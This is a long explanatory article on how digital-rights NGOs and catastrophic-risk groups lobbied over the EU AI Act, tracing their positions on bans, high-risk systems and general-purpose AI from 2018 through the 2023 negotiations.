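# Digital-rights NGOs and catastrophic-risk groups in Brussels AI policy

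## The organisations and the law they argued over

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict duties for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and has separate rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

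Companies, national governments and non-profit organisations all lobbied over the text. The non-profits fell roughly into two sets. Rights and consumer groups focus on fundamental rights, discrimination, surveillance and consumer protection, and mostly point to harm that AI systems already cause. Catastrophic-risk groups concentrate on large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The two sets competed for the same officials' attention and criticised each other, but sometimes signed the same letters.

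### Rights and consumer groups

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of more than 50 NGOs. EDRi's *Our Network* lists Access Now and the Dutch group Bits of Freedom as members and Amnesty International as an observer. The network developed over two decades through work on privacy, surveillance and the power of large platforms, and EDRi's *Who we are* describes AI as a technology that can "amplify social, racial and environmental injustices". Its work on an AI law dates from the Commission's first consultation in 2020. The European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi* introduces Chander, who led the work on the Act and came from anti-racist organising, and Jakubowska, who worked on biometric data. (The fund pools foundation money for European groups that work on AI.) EDRi mainly wants bans, above all on biometric surveillance of public places,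 such as cameras that can identify everyone who walks past.

Access Now began in 2009 as a team of technologists who helped people in Iran get back online around that year's election. It now has more than 130 staff on five continents and a registered office in Belgium, and runs a security helpline for activists and journalists. It was working on European AI policy by 2018. Access Now's *Mapping artificial intelligence strategies in Europe* describes the comparison it published that year of the strategies of the EU, the Council of Europe and several governments. The group mainly asks for "red lines", meaning outright bans on applications that are incompatible with fundamental rights. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* reports that Daniel Leufer, one of the group's analysts, welcomed the idea of prohibitions when the Commission's proposal came out but called the ones on offer "too limited".

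AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation, studies automated decisions made by software that ranks, scores or selects people. In its reply to the Access Now comparison, *AccessNow maps regulatory proposals for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2018), it announced a survey of where such systems were already in use. It has argued that the AI Act should regulate systems according to the harm they can do, whatever technique they use.

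BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is an umbrella body for national consumer associations such as Germany's vzbv and France's UFC-Que Choisir. It had a seat on the Commission's AI expert group from 2018. BEUC asks for consumers to have enforceable rights to complain, get compensation, and sue collectively.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) is a smaller group of lawyers who came to AI from the law on protest and association. It presses for human-rights impact assessments and for the people affected by a system to have a say. It also wrote *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (2024), the European AI & Society Fund's guide to the enforcement phase, which has chapters on technical standards and taking cases to court.

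These groups often work as one coalition. In November 2021, 115 organisations published a joint statement, and Statewatch's notice of it, *EU*, lists EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch among the ten drafters.

### Catastrophic-risk groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit. Brakel and Uuk, who made up its whole EU team in January 2022, described its purpose as reducing "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". NEWS.am dates the Brussels office to mid-2021, just after the Commission's proposal, but FLI had already commented on the 2020 policy paper that preceded the proposal. FLI's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* lists a position paper of August 2021 and a civil-society letter on general-purpose AI of October 2022. FLI's most persistent request was that the Act should cover general-purpose AI. It also runs a website with the text of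 the Act and a tool for checking compliance, which people well outside its circle use.

The Future Society works in the United States and Europe. *The Future Society*, a profile on the non-profit jobs site Idealist, describes the organisation as an adviser to decision-makers since 2014 and gives its mission as aligning AI "through better governance". It tends to work on the details of how rules operate. In May 2026, for example, it published a memo, summarised in its *Research and insights*, on how regulators should interpret the phrase "state of the art" in the duties on advanced models.

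Pour Demain ("for tomorrow") is a think tank with four or five AI staff in Brussels and Switzerland. Its recruitment notice for 2026, *AI Safety Policy Programme Lead*, lists strong implementation of the Code of Practice as the job's main priority. Providers of general-purpose models can use the Code, which is voluntary, to show that they meet their duties under the Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *Jimmy Farrell*, one of the think tank's two leads on EU AI policy previously worked on the Act in a European Parliament committee secretariat.

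The Centre for Future Generations was founded in 2021 and has been headquartered in Brussels since 2023. It covers AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. On the AI Act, it asks above all for mandatory external testing of the most capable models, before developers release them and even before they build them. Its board has since moved the existing advanced-AI portfolio to Arq, a new independent foundation led by Max Reddel. The centre says in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that it too will keep working on AI.

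### Bodies in between, and the limits of the labels

Some organisations deal with both sets but belong fully to neither. The Ada Lovelace Institute is a London research body that studies AI and data from a public-interest standpoint. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has its own policy staff. CDT Europe is the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation in Washington. Its concerns are closest to those of the rights groups, but it took part in the detailed drafting work on general-purpose models. In a joint letter hosted by CDT (2025), participants complained that basic protections for fundamental rights and children were still unresolved at a late stage.

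"Rights and consumer groups" and "catastrophic-risk groups" are observers' shorthand, and some of the groups given the second label would qualify it. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner analysed policy and campaign documents and found a similar split in Brussels civil society between traditional digital-rights groups and newer AI organisations that spoke of existential risk. She attributes the split to the institutions, organisation and finances behind each group.

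This distinction describes the organisations' emphases well but sorts the organisations themselves only roughly. In its appeal for the final text, *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), The Future Society put fundamental rights first, praising the bans on manipulative systems and social scoring, and turned to general-purpose models afterwards. FLI campaigned in early 2024 against pornographic deepfakes, which already had many victims. The Centre for Future Generations wanted more bans than the Act contains, including one on automated decisions about migrants, a proposal that could have come from an EDRi paper. Age does not divide the groups neatly either, since The Future Society is older than AlgorithmWatch.

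Some of the pressure to regulate general-purpose AI came from outside the catastrophic-risk groups. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a New York research body, published a brief arguing that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and must not be exempt from the Act. Its lead signatories included a Mozilla researcher and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and well-known critic of talk about existential risk. FLI had organised its own letter on general-purpose AI six months earlier.

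### How an EU regulation passes

A regulation, the strongest kind of EU law, applies directly in every member state without a national law to carry it out. Only the Commission can propose one. It usually publishes a policy paper first and asks for comments, and for AI that paper was the White Paper of February 2020. That September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the Parliament that algorithms must not be a black box, in a passage quoted in the European AI & Society Fund's *Making the AI Act work* (2023).

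After the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council amend it in parallel. In Parliament, the committees in charge appoint a lead negotiator, the rapporteur, and the other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs. Members propose amendments, and the full Parliament votes on a position. In the Council, officials and then ministers from the national governments agree on their own text. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then meet the Commission in the trilogue, a closed negotiation that settles the final wording. Parliament and the Council must still vote on the result before it becomes law.

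Outsiders have different openings at each stage. Anyone can answer a consultation. A member of Parliament can table an amendment that an NGO has drafted. To influence the Council, an NGO has to persuade ministries in many capitals, which a small Brussels office can hardly do. In the trilogue, NGOs depend on leaks and on friendly negotiators. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now*, Hidvegi, then the organisation's policy and advocacy director, named the shortage of people as a main difficulty. She said her team was tiny compared with the staff that companies, governments and the EU institutions had on the same files, and that this made coalition work essential.

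The argument continues after the final vote, as the Commission writes guidelines on what the Act's terms mean and European standards bodies turn its general duties into technical specifications. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the Code of Practice eases compliance for general-purpose models while the standards are still in preparation. The guidelines, standards and code each have their own consultation, and NGOs have not always found these open. When the Commission asked for views on the Act's bans in December 2024, EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and their partners objected to the short notice, the character limits and the lack of a draft to comment on.

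### What the Act contains

Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning products or applications that contain a model. The legal definition is wide, covering any machine-based system that, with some autonomy, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Act* points out that an elevator might qualify on a strict reading. The law stays within bounds because the duties on a system depend on its intended purpose, roughly the application the developer has in mind.

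The AI Act's strictest tier bans certain practices, including social scoring, some manipulative systems and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public spaces. The next tier covers high-risk systems, which are either safety-relevant parts of products such as medical devices or systems used for listed purposes, including education, recruitment, law enforcement and access to public benefits. Their providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and technical documentation, and make sure that people can oversee the system. Certain other systems carry lighter transparency duties, such as the requirement that chatbot providers make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine.

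General-purpose AI (GPAI) models do not fit this scheme, because a model that can draft a contract, write code and chat about films has no single intended purpose. After a long dispute, lawmakers gave the developers of such models separate duties. Every provider must supply technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model is presumed to belong in this class if the computing power used to train it exceeds a set threshold.

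Supervision is divided the same way, with national authorities overseeing most high-risk systems and the AI Office, part of the Commission, overseeing general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the Office can request evaluations, issue warnings and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover. Groups that care about welfare software therefore have to deal with regulators in every member state, while those that care about frontier models deal mainly with one office in Brussels.

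### Two systems, two parts of the law

Suppose a city's benefits office buys software that scores each claimant's risk of fraud, then sends inspectors to the households with the highest scores. The software causes harm only when the office acts on the scores, such as when a family loses its income over a false alarm or inspectors keep returning to the same poor neighbourhoods.

In a joint statement, AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation*, the rights groups cite a Danish welfare system in which "unusual living arrangements" could count as a sign of risk, and the Dutch child-benefit scandal, in which a postcode could serve as a proxy for a claimant's origin. They also cite SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud detection system that seemed simple and explainable but did great damage, especially to people from minorities.

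A lawyer classifying the city's software under the Act would first check whether it counts as an AI system. If the vendor has written it as a set of fixed rules, it may fall outside the law, which is why the rights groups wanted the Commission to state that comparatively simple systems are within scope. The lawyer would then check whether the software amounts to social scoring, which the Act bans. The groups say that much welfare scoring does, and that the ban should cover it. If the ban does not apply, the software is high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses includes public authorities' decisions to grant, cut or reclaim benefits. The vendor must then check its data for bias and document how the system works. The benefits office must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it starts using the software, and a trained person must oversee the results. The 2026 amending law, the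 AI omnibus, has postponed these high-risk duties, but the bans already apply.

A large language model sold for writing, coding and search might also be able to coach someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen. None of its intended uses is on the high-risk list, so a lawyer who looked only at those would find no problem. But the danger exists as soon as the model does. A user may get instructions from it, or a thief may copy it and remove its safeguards, and by then a rule about proper use comes too late. An effective duty has to fall on the developer before release, as it does under the systemic-risk rules. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see this part of the law as a marked shift from reacting to harm towards preventing it, though they question how enforceable and democratically legitimate the result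 will be.

The two sides also relied on different kinds of evidence. Rights groups could point to court cases and people who had lost money, while catastrophic-risk groups had to argue from where the technology was heading. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations conceded that models such as GPT-4 typically held no more dangerous knowledge than a Google search would turn up, and based its case on later models. People who think laws should respond to documented harm will find this a weak basis for legislation. Its supporters reply that a man-made pandemic may leave no useful time to document the harm.

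The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by intended purpose. It already covered the uses that concerned rights and consumer groups, so they argued over which uses to ban, which to treat as high-risk, and what remedies people would have. The proposal had no rules for models themselves, so catastrophic-risk groups had to get general-purpose AI into the law before they could argue about how to regulate it.

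The two parts overlap in practice. If a vendor builds the city's scoring tool on a general-purpose model, the vendor depends on the model's developer for information it cannot get by itself. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes fundamental rights alongside health, safety and security, which later gave both sets of groups a reason to argue over the same text.

### Timeline

The European Commission's chronology of EU AI policy starts in 2018. WITNESS, an organisation that works on video and human rights, writes in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that general-purpose models already on the market have a further two years to comply.

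| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–June 2018 | The Commission publishes its first AI strategy and appoints an expert group |
| February 2020 | The Commission publishes its White Paper on AI |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2021 | 115 civil-society organisations call for a law that puts fundamental rights first |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees on its position |
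| June 2023 | The Parliament votes on its position |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal in trilogue |
| January 2024 | The Commission sets up the AI Office |
| May 2024 | The Council gives final approval, two months after the Parliament |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans begin to apply |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code of Practice |
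| 2 August 2025 | The duties on general-purpose models begin to apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI omnibus |
| July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force and delays parts of the Act |
| August–December 2026 | The first months in which the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models |

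## 2018 to 2022: fundamental rights and the first drafts

### The expert group and its "red lines"

In June 2018, nearly three years before it proposed a law, the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked them for ethics guidelines and for advice on policy and investment. Both kinds of concern were represented. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and BEUC each had a seat. FLI did not, but one of its co-founders, Jaan Tallinn, was a member. Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and had also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies dangers that could end human civilisation.

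EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* counts 26 business representatives and 21 academics among the group's 56 members, and few ethicists. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, gave the final make-up as 23 members from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. He explained in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022) that the Commission had replaced members who left, which may explain why the totals differ. EUobserver reported that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director of the technology trade association DigitalEurope, saw no imbalance and called the group "very diverse".

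The group's sharpest dispute was over whether the guidelines should name uses of AI that should be off limits in Europe. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was assigned to draft these "red lines" with a machine-learning specialist from the retailer Zalando. In his April 2019 op-ed, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he recalled that their list included lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. By his account, the chairman, a former Nokia executive, first asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable". Industry members then insisted on removing "red lines" altogether, and the published text used the term "critical concerns" instead.

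AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, which draws on interviews with Metzinger and other members, also blames industry. Metzinger had lost the argument and was hardly neutral, but he told AlgorithmWatch that the guidelines were the best document on the subject anywhere. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes about existential risk, had helped him with some of the drafting. Häggström (2019) conceded in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that none of their joint work survived into the final version.

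Metzinger had put loss of control on the same list as social scoring, but the campaign that followed was narrower. In May 2020, EDRi published a paper calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, and a month later it published recommendations for an AI law. EDRi's *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) builds on those two papers. Early in 2021, EDRi and its partners also sent the Commission a joint call for red lines in the coming proposal. They targeted the use of AI by police forces, border agencies and welfare offices, and did not address systems beyond human control.

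They got part of what they wanted. Unlike the guidelines, the April 2021 proposal contained outright bans. Its Article 5 included early versions of the bans on manipulation, social scoring and live facial recognition. Of the three items Metzinger had named, the proposal banned only social scoring. The Commission left military AI outside the law's scope and proposed no ban on uncontrollable systems.

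### Why general-purpose AI fell outside the proposal

Apart from the bans, the duties of a provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, depended on the system's intended purpose. Providers had to meet the high-risk requirements if that purpose fell under one of eight headings in an annex, and otherwise had almost no duties.

A company that released a large language model for "generating text" would therefore have very few obligations, even though customers could use the model to screen job applicants or mark exams.

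The proposal did regulate those customers. A Mozilla brief on general-purpose AI (2022) explained that, under Article 28, a firm that adapted such a system to a specific purpose, or trained it further on its own data, took over all the provider's responsibilities. For example, a small recruitment company that built a CV-screening tool on an American model would have had to answer for the quality of training data it had never seen and could not obtain. The model's developer, which did have the data, would have had no obligations to the company under the Act.

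According to Council minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, the Commission had not thought a definition of general-purpose AI necessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". This approach is consistent with a law about uses, and it spares developers of harmless tools a good deal of paperwork. But it assumes that whoever controls the use can also fix a fault in the model, which is often untrue when someone else trained it. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared fitting general-purpose systems into the law to putting a square peg in a round hole.

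There were several proposals to fix this. Computer Weekly reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the law to judge a system by its "reasonably foreseeable purpose" instead of the purpose its provider declared. In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Engler and Renda (2022) called for clearer rules on who counts as the provider when several firms contribute to one product, and an explicit exemption for people who put open-source software online. FLI wanted the law to place duties on the developers themselves.

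### What each side asked for in 2021

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made its case in the Commission's consultation on the proposal with its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021. Researchers at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had helped to found also sent in comments. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues asked for a wider high-risk list and more attention to harms to society in their *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021).

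The rights groups published their joint position, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), on 30 November, with nine demands. The number of signatories varies between copies. The text gives 114, AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists 115, and a copy on the site of Amnesty's Belgian section has 120 names. The lists include FLI, which therefore endorsed the rights groups' programme within four months of filing its own. They do not include The Future Society or BEUC, although ANEC, which represents consumers in technical standard-setting, helped to draft the text. A footnote describes the statement as a "baseline agreement", which left signatories free to go further.

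The demands differed most over bans. The November signatories wanted a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public places, live or from recordings, without the exceptions for police. They also wanted to ban emotion recognition, software that infers character or political views from people's bodies, crime prediction by police, and the profiling of migrants in ways that restrict the right to asylum. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) concentrated on one ban, against manipulation. Its *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021) summarises its position as a ban on all AI manipulation that harms fundamental rights or seriously distorts people's decisions. FLI thought this ban should include addictive advertising technology.

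Their closest agreement on substance was also about manipulation. The Commission proposed banning manipulative systems only if they used "subliminal techniques" and were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The November signatories wanted to remove the harm test, arguing that undermining someone's autonomy is itself a harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (January 2022) likewise objected to manipulation as a violation of autonomy. It asked lawmakers to delete the word "subliminal" and to count harm to society as well as to individuals.

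The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was more cautious in its drafting, though. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) proposed amendments that borrowed the word "significant" from Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the Parliament, to avoid regulating too much. A significant distortion of behaviour would have been enough for the general ban, but the ban on systems that exploit vulnerable groups would still have required significant harm.

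The November signatories and FLI both objected that the Commission could add new systems to the high-risk list only under the eight existing headings. The signatories wanted it to be able to add headings too, and named healthcare and insurance as immediate candidates. They also wanted the list of bans to be open to updating in the same way. In March 2022, FLI proposed that a system should qualify if it met either of the Commission's two conditions for an addition, instead of both, which would have let the Commission add systems outside the eight headings. FLI cited BEUC as an ally on this point.

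They disagreed about how much a list of fixed categories could cover. In the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, Brakel (2021) asked for an assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. According to the newsletter, for example, the proposed Act would cover an AI system when it graded students but not when it recommended biased teaching materials. The rights groups also thought that fixed categories missed part of the risk, but they were concerned with the setting, because a tool might be tolerable in one office and dangerous in another.

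The rights groups and FLI differed less on redress. The proposal gave people affected by AI no rights of their own. The November signatories asked for a right not to be subject to unlawful systems, a right to an explanation, a remedy for individuals and groups, and a complaint procedure that let public-interest organisations trigger an investigation. FLI also wanted people to be able to take legal action, according to the *Literature note on Future of Life*, a reader's summary of the 2021 paper. It also called for protection for whistleblowers inside AI companies, arguing that developers may be the only people who can see a risk coming. The rights groups had worked out their remedies in much more detail, probably because they take cases to court.

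The November signatories thought the Commission had placed too much responsibility on developers and too little on users, while FLI wanted to shift more of it to developers. In the drafts, a "user" was the organisation that deploys a system, such as a benefits office, and not the person it makes decisions about. The signatories wanted users to assess the effects on fundamental rights before switching on any high-risk system, to check that the system complied with the law, and to enter each deployment in a public database.

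These positions are compatible, because a law can put duties on both the benefits office, which knows its claimants, and the developer, which knows its model. But a campaign has to choose which issues to raise in its meetings, and general-purpose AI does not appear in the nine demands of November 2021.

FLI and the rights groups disagreed in principle about how much power unelected bodies should have, but this got little attention at the time. FLI worried that the law would fall behind the technology, and the same reader's summary quotes its proposal that the planned European AI Board should be able to change the rules "on its own and without restrictions". The rights groups feared that unelected bodies would take political decisions. They described standards organisations as opaque and dominated by industry, and wanted legislators to decide everything except purely technical matters. By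 March 2022 FLI had scaled back its proposal to a board that would monitor general-purpose AI and give opinions.

FLI argued from bias, advertising and the micro-targeting of voters, and hardly presented itself as an organisation concerned with extinction. Its evidence against GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was that the model associated Muslims with violence. The newsletter that summarised this feedback also announced, under a separate heading, a $25 million grant programme for reducing existential risk. FLI may have chosen its examples tactically, but it is at least as likely that present failures were the best evidence available in 2021 for regulating the developers of general models, whatever one feared from later models.

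### General-purpose AI in the Council

The Council presidency passes to a different member state every six months, and the country in charge writes the compromise texts. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021. Its November draft was the first to mention general-purpose AI, but mainly to exclude it. Releasing such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act, and anyone who gave it a regulated purpose would count as its provider. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigned against an exclusion of this kind in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). It borrowed an argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, that exempting large developers would stifle innovation among the smaller firms that had to bear the burden instead.

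France took over in January 2022 and reversed the approach. Its May text put requirements on the providers of general-purpose systems themselves. These were lighter than the high-risk rules, and providers would check their own compliance through "internal control", whereas FLI had asked for an outside body to take part. The Commission now agreed that the law should cover these systems, but the member states were divided. According to minutes of 17 May, some governments welcomed the change and others insisted that general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation".

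Those minutes come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which used freedom-of-information requests to reconstruct the lobbying that followed. Its report, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), quotes Google's complaint to the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to providers of general-purpose AI. In a July 2022 paper, Google argued that such systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the requirements would be difficult or impossible to meet. Google had made a similar case in public that April at a conference it sponsored, where two of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act also appeared.

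Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which held the presidency from July, that it saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI. It argued that nobody can comply with high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. In September the US government sent the Czechs an informal paper that called the obligations "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". In late November the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) was still asking for an exemption in its *Position paper* (2022).

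Some of the pressure came in the name of smaller companies. In September, BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft helped to create, organised a letter urging the EU to reject the French approach. BSA warned of severe damage to open-source development, because volunteers who contributed code might become responsible for compliance. Sebastiano Toffaletti, then head of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some small firms in his network to sign, and that the alliance had advised against it. Allied for Startups signed the letter. Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta sponsor the group, though it says it forms its positions with its start-up members.

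These documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but weaker evidence that lobbying decided the outcome. Several governments already opposed regulation in May, and Schyns acknowledges that the Council's secrecy makes influence hard to trace. Not all the objections were self-serving. Microsoft was right that some high-risk requirements make little sense without a known use, and Engler and Renda, who were not lobbying for the industry, also wanted to protect people who share open-source software. But the companies' position did not address how a small customer could fix a defect in a model that only Google or Microsoft could inspect.

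### The joint letter of October 2022

On 25 October 2022, ten organisations put that objection to the members of the European Parliament in *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the letter, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). The signatories included the rights groups Access Now, EDRi, ECNL, Bits of Freedom, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Poland's Panoptykon Foundation, along with FLI and The Future Society. This was an early joint position on the subject that would later divide the rights groups from the catastrophic-risk groups, and this time the rights groups were supporting a cause that FLI had been pressing for more than a year.

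The signatories wanted developers of general-purpose systems to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems before release, however they made the systems available to others. They argued that developers were able to act, since only a handful of companies build these systems and those companies have the money, computing power and researchers. Several hundred products can be built on one system, and a defect in it carries through to all of them. The businesses that make those products do not know how the developer designed the model and usually cannot change it.

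The letter went further than FLI's own March proposal, which had asked developers to meet the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, but the other requirements only "to the fullest extent possible". The letter dropped that qualification. It also reflected the rights groups' main concern from the previous November, since users would still have to provide human oversight and do further testing for their particular high-risk use.

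FLI's influence is visible in the definition. The signatories defined general-purpose systems by what they can do, including tasks they were not specifically trained for, and cited a paper whose five authors included Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk of FLI. The Czech draft of that October defined the systems by what the provider *intends* them to do, which would make it easier for a company to argue that its model was not general-purpose.

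The harms in the letter, however, were familiar to digital-rights lawyers: extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and leaks of personal data. The letter did not mention biological weapons or extinction. Rights groups could therefore sign it without accepting FLI's view of the future or requiring FLI to abandon it.

Some of the letter's ten signatories are themselves members of EDRi, so the list overstates the number of independent organisations that shared this view. AlgorithmWatch and BEUC did not sign. Still, the letter committed the best-known digital-rights network in Brussels to supporting strict duties on developers five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and months before FLI's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development made cooperation harder.

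### The Council postpones the decision

The ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022. They kept general-purpose AI in the text, with the definition that depended on the provider's intention, as AlgorithmWatch later pointed out in a note on the wording. But they did not decide what providers would have to do. The Commission would first carry out a consultation and an impact assessment, then decide through an implementing act how to adapt the high-risk requirements. Schyns put the delay at a year and a half or more.

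The text did not give the companies the exemption they wanted, but it also lacked the concrete duties for developers that the NGOs had sought. The rest was worse for the rights groups. It narrowed the definition of AI and added exceptions for law enforcement and national security, which ECNL attacked as a threat to digital rights.

Civil-society representatives told Schyns that they had found the Parliament more receptive than the Council, but its political groups disagreed about general-purpose systems. In their amendments of 2022, the Greens and the Left proposed to treat any system with indeterminate uses as high-risk, which came close to what the ten organisations wanted. The liberal Renew group wanted the original developers to follow only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) would have added data governance, risk management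 and transparency, and the conservative ECR group wanted no obligations on general-purpose systems as such. At the start of 2023 the Parliament's working draft still had no rules for these systems, only a margin note that the negotiators would deal with them separately.

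## 2023: the final negotiations on the AI Act

### Duties for the developers of models

The Parliament's negotiators turned to the gap in their draft about four months after ChatGPT's release. In April, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) advised them in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* that the developers of general-purpose models must have duties of their own. Most of the eight lead authors worked at the AI Now Institute, Mozilla, or the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

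Like the ten organisations that had written to the Parliament in October 2022, the group argued that only a model's developer can correct a fault that affects every product built on the model. Its examples included models that had memorised phone numbers and medical documents. It added that regulating only products would let developers earn money from other firms' products without being responsible for them.

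The paper also criticised an escape clause in the Council's text of December 2022. A developer could avoid its duties by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, as long as it had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The paper compared such exclusions to privacy notices, which companies publish as a formality and which tell people little about what happens to their data.

They wanted the law to reach well beyond chatbots and cover fairly mundane models, such as those that predict health risks from hospital records or allocate welfare benefits. Oddly, they recommended following the Council's definition, although it depended on the provider's intention. They also advised against writing specific tests into the law. A facial recognition model can score well on a test overall but much worse on racial minorities, and researchers had agreed on very few tests for language models.

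Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* reports 57 signatories. AlgorithmWatch signed as an organisation and Daniel Leufer of Access Now in his own name. So did four people from The Future Society, several researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies advanced AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American catastrophic-risk group. Neither EDRi nor the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is on the list. People from both sides signed even though FLI's open letter calling for a pause in AI development had appeared only weeks earlier. They could do so because the document dealt with privacy, discrimination and the power of large companies, and did not mention catastrophe. It called the risks "inherently systemic", but the term referred to effects on whole populations, such as those of a face database scraped from the web.

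The Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, promised rules for foundation models that same April, and the position the Parliament adopted in June included them. Its Article 28b put duties directly on developers, whether or not anyone used the model for a high-risk purpose. Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes these as a duty of due diligence. Developers had to show that they had done what they could to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check their training data for bias, and limit the environmental impact. They also had to involve independent experts in finding risks and testing models, and document what a model could and could not do.

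Both sets of groups supported this approach but wanted to strengthen different parts of it. In its recommendations for the trilogue that July, the Future of Life Institute (2023) put general-purpose AI first, including its definition, the division of duties between developers and their customers, and checks by outside bodies.

BEUC cared more about which products the rules would cover. According to Mangin's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament’s approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*, it wanted companies to publish their risk assessments with a short version for consumers, and to keep a generative system off the market if they could not reduce the risks they had found. BEUC's *AI Act* (2023), a letter to policymakers dated 2 October, warned that rules confined to high-risk uses would hardly touch ChatGPT or the companion chatbot Replika. BEUC also opposed limiting the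 rules to large companies, arguing that consumers who suffer harm do not care how big the company is and that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently.

Mozilla, which develops open-source software, wanted lighter duties for small open-source projects. In a footnote to its letter to the negotiators, *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), the Mozilla Foundation said that Mozilla was not asking to exempt its own commercial work. Mozilla argued that the negotiators should not give up the duties on original developers, a broad definition, or the removal of the Council's escape clause. It also thought that the Parliament's definition of a foundation model relied too much on the amount of training data, and should take account of the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

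These requests were compatible as long as the rules were strict for everyone. The groups' reasons for them mattered more once negotiators began looking for ways to lighten the rules. Exempting small models would be a loss for campaigners worried about biased or manipulative chatbots. Campaigners worried about help with biological weapons could accept that exemption more easily, because the danger grows with a model's abilities.

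### The rights groups' other campaigns

In July, 150 organisations presented the trilogue negotiators with 18 demands in Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*. Duties on general-purpose providers came last. The signatories asked for "a clear set of obligations", without specifying them, so that smaller providers and users would not carry burdens better suited to the original developers.

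The signatories were far more specific in their other demands. Eight concern rights and redress for people affected by AI. The signatories wanted organisations to assess and publish the effects on fundamental rights before each use of a high-risk system, and public-interest groups to be able to complain to a regulator in their own name. Eight more deal with police, migration and national security, beginning with a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public places. EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International were among the 13 organisations that drafted the text. FLI, which had signed the rights groups' programme in November 2021, did not sign this one.

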